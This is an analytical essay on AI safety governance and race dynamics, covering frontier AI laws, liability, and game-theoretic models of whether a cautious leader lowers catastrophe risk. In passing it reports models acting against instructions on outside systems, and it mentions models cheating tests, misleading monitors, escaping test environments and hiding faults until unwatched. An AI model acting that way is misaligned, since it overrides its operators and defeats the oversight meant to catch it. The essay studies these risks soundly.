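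AI companies mostly investigate their own accidents. Government institutes test some models, but no AI body has the standing of the National Transportation Safety Board. Finance shows the risk of letting companies judge themselves. In 2004, American regulators let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Four years later, after the banks had badly misjudged the housing market, the official in charge called the programme "fundamentally flawed", according to the National Commission.

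AI also changes faster than reactors or aircraft. A safety lesson from a 1975 jet still applied to most jets in 1985, but a test that finds problems in one generation of AI models may miss them in the next.

### Laws that bind any frontier developer

Three laws now set some minimum for frontier developers, whatever their leaders believe.

| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Largest fine | Status in December 2026 |
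|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models sold in the EU, with stricter duties above about 10^25 training operations | Test models, reduce large-scale risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers using more than 10^26 training operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
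| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same large developers | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The EU also has a code of practice that developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess four kinds of large-scale risk, including loss of control over AI, and promote a "healthy risk culture". They agree to go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable. Mistral signed, so a company whose leaders play down extreme risks now has to examine them. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign and must show in some other way that it complies.

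These rules leave companies a lot of discretion. Under the code, developers choose their own criteria for an acceptable risk. California makes a company's voluntary promise to follow its own framework legally binding, but the company can rewrite the framework if it publishes its reasons. New York's legislature voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated a final text without the ban. The fines also vary widely. A developer with $50 billion in revenue could owe the EU $1.5 billion, but it could owe California only $1 million for a violation.

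Over a long timeline, the laws could also become outdated. As training becomes more efficient, developers may be able to train a dangerous model with fewer operations than the threshold, unless lawmakers keep lowering it. All three laws would largely not apply to a military project.

There is some evidence that law affects practice. The Future of Life Institute observed that the five companies with safety frameworks published or updated fuller versions as American and European deadlines approached. Its reviewers also thought that the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely reflected China's regulations, not the companies' own initiative. But they considered it "complete passivity" for a developer of very advanced AI to leave its strategy entirely to the government. Mistral came last in the institute's index even though it is based in the EU. Regulation evidently can lead companies to produce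 documents and run tests sooner than it leads them to look for dangers on their own initiative.

### Attempts to override the states

The American laws could be blocked or overridden before they have much effect. In November 2025, Republicans in Congress were trying again to block enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). The next month, President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge such laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules override state AI laws where the two conflict.

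Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. The state laws therefore stand, but the pressure may still have had an effect. In 2024, Colorado passed a broad AI law that dealt mainly with discrimination. In May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department, the state replaced it with a weaker one.

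Congress could override the states properly, and might offer something in return. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. It would also have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Still, regular audits would have brought AI closer to the nuclear model than any of the three existing laws does.

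The two representatives' FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new duties on developers for openness about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. California's and New York's laws cover much the same areas. But in November, Trahan proposed keeping any state law more protective than the federal one. Her version will have a better chance in the House when Democrats take over in January, but the Senate and the president would still have to agree. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found that lawmakers were more willing to regulate than before but had no quick way to pass a law.

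### Strict liability

Some people would rather make developers pay for harm than tell them how to prevent it. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which is difficult when there is no agreed standard for it. Under strict liability, the developer pays however careful it was, as the owner of a tiger does in many places. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) links the idea's growing popularity to the year's incidents and to the companies' own warnings.

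Strict liability has some appeal as a minimum standard because it would apply to whichever developer led, and regulators would not have to know in advance which precautions work. A developer that expected to pay for its accidents would have a reason to look for cheap ways to avoid them.

Kahn also reports serious drawbacks to the threat of lawsuits. It might not work, and it could curtail open-weight models, whose developers cannot control how people use them. It might also push AI companies into their customers' businesses, presumably because a developer liable for every use of its model would want to control those uses and keep the profits.

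Liability is also a weaker deterrent against catastrophes, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. If a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $20 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $200 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $10 billion. If the catastrophe destroyed the courts, the company would pay no damages. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal a much larger risk, so that developers pay for that risk while they still can. Courts would then have to estimate how large the catastrophe might have been.

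The nuclear industry's history suggests that safety can improve without unlimited liability. American law limits what plant operators owe the public after an accident, yet their safety standards rose. They still had to insure their own plants, and the insurer could see the grades they received from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's safety body. AI companies might get much of the same benefit from insurers with access to independent inspections, if any insurer were willing to cover the risk.

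### What the incidents of 2026 changed

AI has recently had the kind of accident that other industries learned from. On several occasions in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic models acted against instructions on outside systems, without causing a catastrophe. In response, OpenAI halted development twice, and Anthropic cut its internal evaluations off from the live internet.

The government also reacted in October, when the White House ordered Anthropic and other frontier developers to disclose any such incidents immediately and help the affected organisations repair the damage. Kahn calls this the closest the Trump administration had come to imposing a requirement on the labs. The order was needed partly because Anthropic had told the authorities about some incidents only months after they happened, apparently because it had just found them in old logs. Such incidents can go unnoticed for much longer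 than a plane crash would.

The changes so far have been narrow and have come mainly from the companies whose own models had misbehaved. OpenAI needed a second halt within about two months of the first. Competition also continued, with Meta announcing in October that its newest model had reached the frontier. The oil industry shows how a narrow response can fail. After the Exxon Valdez tanker spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, companies and regulators made oil transport safer. But they did too little to apply the same lessons to deepwater drilling, as the National Commission found after the 2010 blowout in the Gulf of Mexico. AI companies could likewise restrict what their agents do on the internet without addressing why the agents ignored instructions.

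Incidents are also only one influence on a company, and its standards can rise or fall quickly. In the Future of Life Institute's ratings, Meta rose and xAI fell within half a year. Meta's rise shows that a company outside the leading three can improve quickly. But the institute also criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways, and told it to bring its culture into line with its policy. Fear of reporting bad news among engineers is a bad sign even when a company's written procedures are good. xAI's fall shows that companies do not necessarily improve with time.

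### Whether anyone would be left to learn

Critics of the optimistic view can accept all the figures about aviation and nuclear power and still reject the comparison with AI. Airlines became safer by learning from repeated crashes, which killed hundreds of people but left others able to investigate. If the first major AI accident is a takeover, or a pandemic that someone created with a model's help, there might be no chance to learn from it, and the long decline in airline deaths would be a poor guide to whether AI will become safer.

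Optimists answer that smaller incidents will come first. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission studies events that could have led to a meltdown and estimates how close each came. AI has similar precursors, such as models that cheat on tests, mislead the people monitoring them or break out of a test environment. Systems that are not yet very capable should try such things clumsily and get caught, so researchers can study the attempts before a system appears that could succeed. The events of 2026 support this answer, though it is only a partial one.

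But warnings only help if people act on them. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near a Washington airport, killing more than 60 people (Fortune, 2025). Investigators then found more than 15,000 cases in about three years of government records where helicopters and airliners had passed too close to each other around that airport. If aviation, the industry with the best record of learning, can overlook warnings like these, AI companies under commercial pressure could easily overlook the ones in their logs.

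Another weakness of AI precursors is that a model, unlike a cracked pipe, might hide its faults by behaving well until it could get away with behaving badly. Training a model until its misbehaviour disappears may fix the problem, or it may teach the model to conceal it, which would leave the danger in place without the warnings. Companies do not yet have a reliable way to tell which has happened.

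Smaller incidents would therefore help more if there were more time between the first clear warnings and the first system that could cause a catastrophe. Later arrival of such a system would probably lengthen that interval if AI progressed slowly throughout, but not if progress stalled for fifteen years and then resumed very quickly. If AI companies had a decade to respond, they would have about as long as American nuclear operators took to halve their risk of unplanned shutdowns. Two years would be less time than it took to replace the managers responsible for one badly run plant, Peach Bottom, after INPO's first reports on it.

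## How much the leader's caution changes the risk of catastrophe

A longer timeline could make every developer safer but also put a less careful one in the lead. Whether the overall risk then rises or falls depends on the size of each change and on how much a leader's caution can affect the outcome. People who study AI risk disagree widely about how much it can.

### Adding up the risk

The total risk of catastrophe, R, is a sum over all the developers who might be leading when AI becomes dangerous. Each one contributes the chance that it leads (p) multiplied by the risk if it does (r):

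R = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + p₃r₃ + …

R can change through the odds of leading (the composition effect) or through the developers' own risks (the within-developer effect).

Suppose, as an invented example, that careful developers start with a 90% chance of leading and would run a 10% risk of catastrophe. Less careful developers have the other 10% chance of leading and would run a 20% risk. The total risk is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 20% = 11%. If the two groups are equally likely to lead some years later and nothing else has changed, the total risk is 15%. These odds of leading match the earlier estimates of turnover after two and ten years.

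Now suppose the extra time also cuts every developer's risk by a quarter, to 7.5% and 15%. The total risk is then 11.25%, only slightly more than at the start. The less careful group's chance of leading has risen by 40 percentage points. This adds 4 points to the total if we use the early risks, which are 10 points apart, or 3 points if we use the later risks, which are 7.5 points apart. If we average the two methods, the change in who leads adds 3.5 points and the cut in developers' risk removes 3.25.

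Later arrival carries the same risk as earlier arrival if every developer cuts its risk by about 27%, which lowers the total from 15% to 11%. Over eight years, that is a little under 4% a year, a slower improvement than airlines sustained for half a century. If only one group improved, the careful group would have to cut its risk by 80% to bring the total down to 11%, while the less careful group would have to cut its risk by 40%.

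The result also changes with the gap between the two groups. In this table, the careful group's risk stays at 10% and the odds shift as before.

| Less careful group's risk | Total at the start | Total later, with no improvement | Cut needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 10.2% | 11% | 7% |
| 15% | 10.5% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 20% | 11% | 15% | 27% |
| 40% | 13% | 25% | 48% |
| 80% | 17% | 45% | 62% |

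The break-even cut depends only on the ratio between the two risks, so risks of 1% and 2% would also require a cut of 27%. Nobody has measured this ratio for real companies. One Safety Index reviewer saw only marginal differences between companies on the largest risks. If the reviewer is right, the top row is the closest to reality, and even slow progress in safety would make later arrival less dangerous.

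### Why a developer's risk is not fixed

The formula treats each developer's risk as fixed, but it may depend on whether the developer is ahead. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. If companies behave similarly, a reckless follower might become more careful once it led, and today's leaders might become less careful if they fell behind. A change of leader would then affect risk less than the companies' current behavior suggests. This is only weak evidence, because playing a game is very different from running a company.

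The risk a developer poses may also depend on how many rivals it has, as in the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that, in a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a more fragmented industry puts more of its resources into speed. If more companies reach the frontier over time, the risk from a given developer could therefore rise.

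The leader may not be the developer that matters most. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer determines the outcome. Suppose a careful leader and a careless follower both build dangerous systems, with independent 10% and 20% risks of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%, whichever developer finishes first. The leader's caution matters much more if the first very powerful system settles the contest, for example because its owner can use it to stop rivals or protect the world from their systems.

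### Grace's three races

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts replied to Scott Alexander's essay and similar arguments by questioning whether AI development is an arms race at all. She compared three simple games in which two players each decide whether to build AI.

In every game, a player who builds gives up one unit. In the arms race, a player who builds alone takes the other's ten units. In the "suicide race", if either player builds, both lose their ten units. In the "safety-or-suicide race", building has a 50% chance of destroying everything, and otherwise the arms race goes ahead as usual. The table gives one player's average result.

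| | Arms race | Suicide race | Safety-or-suicide race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither player builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this player builds | +9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only the rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |

In the arms race, a player does better by building, whether or not the rival builds. In the suicide race, a player does better by not building, even if the rival builds. In the safety-or-suicide race, a player does best by copying the rival, so both could safely hold back if each trusted the other to do the same.

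The chance of destruction determines which of these situations the players are in. With Grace's payoffs, a player gains by building alone if that chance is below 45%. Above 90%, a player should not build even if its rival is building. Grace made up the payoffs and points out that extinction is much worse than ten times the cost of building AI. If extinction meant losing 100 units instead of ten, the lower threshold would fall to about 8%, but the upper one would stay at 90%. A player whose rival is already building faces the same chance of extinction whether or not it builds too, so how bad extinction is doesn't affect its decision.

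Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this the "cancellation effect" and finds it in a more elaborate model of two players racing to deploy human-level AI. If the effect holds in reality, leaders who believe a catastrophe would be terrible may still race once they think a rival is racing, so their fear would do more to prevent a race than to stop one.

Grace also argues that it is futile for the more safety-minded team to win if nobody knows how to make the system safe, because the team could not act on its good intentions. Winning may also require hurrying, which leaves less time to learn how to make it safe.

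### Safety work that helps a rival

In a fuller model, which Grace published as a spreadsheet, two players divide their effort between safety and capability. A player is more likely to build human-level AI first if it invests more in capability relative to its rival. Each player's total safety is its own safety work plus a fraction of the other's, because research spreads.

Her example seems at first to favour racing. AI built without enough safety has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The opponent puts everything into capability and is a worse steward, with a 5% chance of spoiling the future even if its AI is safe. If our player also puts everything into capability, it has a 50% chance of winning. If it puts everything into safety, it is certain to lose, but half of its safety work benefits the opponent.

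In this model, our player should still put everything into safety. If both race, whoever wins has no safety. If our player works only on safety, the reckless opponent wins but is halfway to full safety. If the chance of doom falls in proportion, from 7% to 3.5%, that reduction is worth more to our player than a 50% chance of winning.

The same reasoning applies to the invented developers with risks of 10% and 20%. If the careful company races and wins half the time, the expected risk is 15%. If it drops out and publishes safety research instead, the careless company wins, but the risk falls below 15% if the research cuts that company's risk by more than a quarter. The case for keeping careful companies in front therefore depends on their rivals ignoring much of what they publish, or on careful companies being unable to do good research without competing at the frontier. Either is possible.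 Grace acknowledges that a rival might not use the research, and she thinks her models are flawed and sensitive to their settings. She claims only that it is far from obvious whether a player should speed up or slow down.

### Hurrying because others would be worse

In an article for Time, Grace compared AI developers to people standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. They could all get there by stepping carefully. But one of them reasons that although sprinting might break the ice, he can sprint more carefully than Bob, who might decide to sprint.

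Tan describes the same temptation mathematically. A player's chance of deploying AI safely is π, the prize for doing so is V, the cost of deployment is I, and a catastrophe costs everyone D. If the winner takes the whole prize, the advantage of deploying first instead of second is:

π(self) × V − I + D × (π(self) − π(rival))

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium", the value a player sees in keeping a less safe rival from going first. Suppose a company believes it has a 90% chance of deploying safely and its rival has an 80% chance. The prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10 and a catastrophe costs 1,000. The ordinary profit from going first is 80, and the saviour premium is 100, so this company would want to deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing. Its desire to hurry increases with how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be.

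The belief can have this effect even if it is false, and two rivals can each believe it of the other. In Tan's model, hurrying also raises the risk, because the chance of an unsafe deployment falls exponentially with time spent on safety research. If a company that would have reached a 10% risk in its planned time cut that time by 30%, its risk would be 20%, the same as its careless rival's.

Tan's model covers only the end of a race, when a rival really might deploy first and the loser gets almost nothing, so it gives no reason to hurry when the nearest careless company is a year behind.

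### When selfish firms slow down

A leader might also hold back without caring about humanity. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that want only profit. Each chooses how fast to improve its AI, while safety research advances at a fixed speed that neither controls. Whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits forever.

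When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the firms can settle into a pattern in which the leader races a certain distance beyond what is safe, then pauses until safety work or its rival catches up. At intermediate risk, either pattern can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Slowing down is harder to sustain when firms can hide their unreleased models, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

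The model also shows how much risk selfish firms would accept. Suppose two evenly matched firms' profits grow by 20% a year when both race, and safety advances half as fast as the racing firms. They do better by slowing to the pace of safety only if racing carries a risk of disaster above 10% a year. At a constant 5% a year, both would prefer to race, even though the chance of disaster would reach about 39% within a decade.

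Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would slow down more readily if they took society's losses into account. Caring about other people therefore makes the most difference when the risk is too low to make a selfish owner slow down but far too high for everyone else. A leader's beliefs matter too, because a firm that thinks the risk is zero will race however high the risk really is.

### Spending a lead on precautions

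A careful leader can reduce risk most directly by using its lead to delay deployment while it takes extra precautions. Bostrom considers a front-runner that does this with the first AI system capable of doing most human work. He finds such a pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. If the danger is very clear, the competitor might agree to stop as well.

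He expects the time just after such a system exists to be unusually valuable, because researchers could study the system itself instead of guessing from its predecessors, and could use it to help with the work. He imagines very rapid progress in safety for some weeks or months, then fast progress for about another year before the easier problems run out.

Suppose, to put invented numbers on this, that any developer's system would carry a 20% risk if it deployed immediately. The first three months of work on the finished system would cut the risk by 40%, and each later month would cut it by another 3%. A careless leader deploys at once. A careful leader uses its whole lead first, so its final risk depends on how long that lead is:

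| Length of lead | Careful leader's risk | Reduction due to its caution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 19.2% | 0.8 points |
| 3 months | 12% | 8 points |
| 1 year | 9.1% | 10.9 points |

A careful leader with a lead of only a week is therefore hardly safer than a careless one. Bostrom estimates that today's leads are a few months. That could be enough to gain much of the early benefit, but only if the leader is willing to use nearly all of its lead.

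If the top three developers are all careful and agree to wait together, they can wait as long as their lead over the fourth developer lasts, instead of being limited by their smaller leads over one another. Such an agreement could therefore reduce risk more than a larger lead for any one of them.

### How hard alignment is

How much a careful leader can do with extra time depends most on how hard it is to align very powerful AI. If almost any developer would succeed, a careless leader would do little harm. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* argues that the world has a "nontrivial chance" of avoiding AI takeover even if the safety field stops growing and makes no surprising discoveries. Success may therefore not require an exceptional leader, even if alignment is not easy. The *Playbook* still lists successful but careful AI projects among four ways to reduce the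 risk, but notes that many people worried about AI think such projects do more harm than good.

By contrast, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares regard catastrophe from superintelligence as almost certain and call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, according to Bostrom's description of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If they are right, careful testing would barely reduce the risk. The only caution that would help much is refusing to build superintelligence, and that would work only if everyone else refused too.

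Between these views, the leader's care could be decisive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks the risk of disaster depends heavily on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is going on inside it, and whether they will hold it back if something looks wrong. He rejects the comparison to rolling dice, where the odds are fixed. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei also runs a company whose existence makes most sense if he is right. But he does not think diligence alone is enough, and in September he called for slowing capability improvements so that work on preventing harm could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

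An essay on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes what such diligence might involve. Developers would audit a model several times during training, using many methods at once. If they saw signs of misalignment, they would look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. If they kept failing, they would change their plans and try to explain why the problem seemed intractable. A careless company could run the same audits but release the model despite signs of misalignment.

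How much a leader's caution reduces the risk depends on how informative the safety tests are. Bostrom models a test that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk of causing catastrophe. Suppose a new system is equally likely to be nearly safe, with a 1% risk, or terrible, with an 80% risk. A leader who ignores the tests runs a risk of about 40%. One who launches only after a pass runs a risk of about 14% at launch, and requiring two independent passes lowers it to about 4%. But if a terrible system can behave well whenever it is tested, it could pass both tests for the same reason, so the second pass would add little and the careful leader's advantage would be much smaller.

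Another set of invented risks shows how much these views matter to the later-leader argument. As before, the chance of a less careful leader rises from 10% to 50%, and nobody's methods improve.

| Difficulty of alignment | Careful leader's risk | Less careful leader's risk | Rise in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1% | 1.5% | 0.2 points |
| Possible with great care | 10% | 40% | 12 points |
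| Nearly impossible | 90% | 95% | 2 points |

Someone who thinks all three are equally likely should expect the change of leaders to add about 4.7 points, 4 of them from the middle row. So later leaders are a worry mainly if alignment is hard but careful people can manage it.

The difficulty of alignment can also change over time. If alignment is nearly impossible with today's methods, the total risk at the start is 90.5%. If years of research made it possible with great care, the total would fall to 25%, even with a 50% chance of a careless leader. The leader's caution would then matter far more than before, but waiting would still have been much safer. Waiting could instead raise the risk if a new kind of AI turned out to be harder to align than today's.

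### Why Forethought expects takeover risk to fall

According to Forethought, the best reason to think that short timelines might be safer is that superintelligence is more likely to come from today's methods if it arrives sooner. Today's models learn first from human writing, which gives them a detailed understanding of human values that developers can build on in later training. A system that had learned from scratch by winning strategy games would probably be much harder to align.

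Forethought concludes that AI takeover is probably less likely on longer timelines, partly because it expects AI to improve more slowly once it can do AI research. It expects this partly because whatever makes progress difficult before AI research is automated should also make it difficult afterwards. Slower improvement would help because many plans for preventing takeover use weaker, trusted models to watch over stronger ones, help train them and strengthen important computer systems against attack. These plans work less well if each new model is far more capable than the last.

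However, Forethought does not weigh the leader's caution directly in this verdict. It treats safety researchers' loss of influence mainly as a limit on how much they could improve the future if humanity avoids a takeover. It also gives no figure for how far the risk of takeover would fall. In the first invented example, each developer's risk would have to fall by at least 27% to offset the change of leaders. Two decades of research and slower progress could plausibly achieve that, unless the leading developer ignored the results.

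Safety researchers can partly make up for lost influence by finding methods as cheap to use as Anthropic's redesigned filters. They can also try to gain influence where future leaders may be. Forethought thinks building a community of AI safety researchers in China is more valuable on longer timelines, because the work would take many years and China's attitude to safety would be more likely to matter by then.
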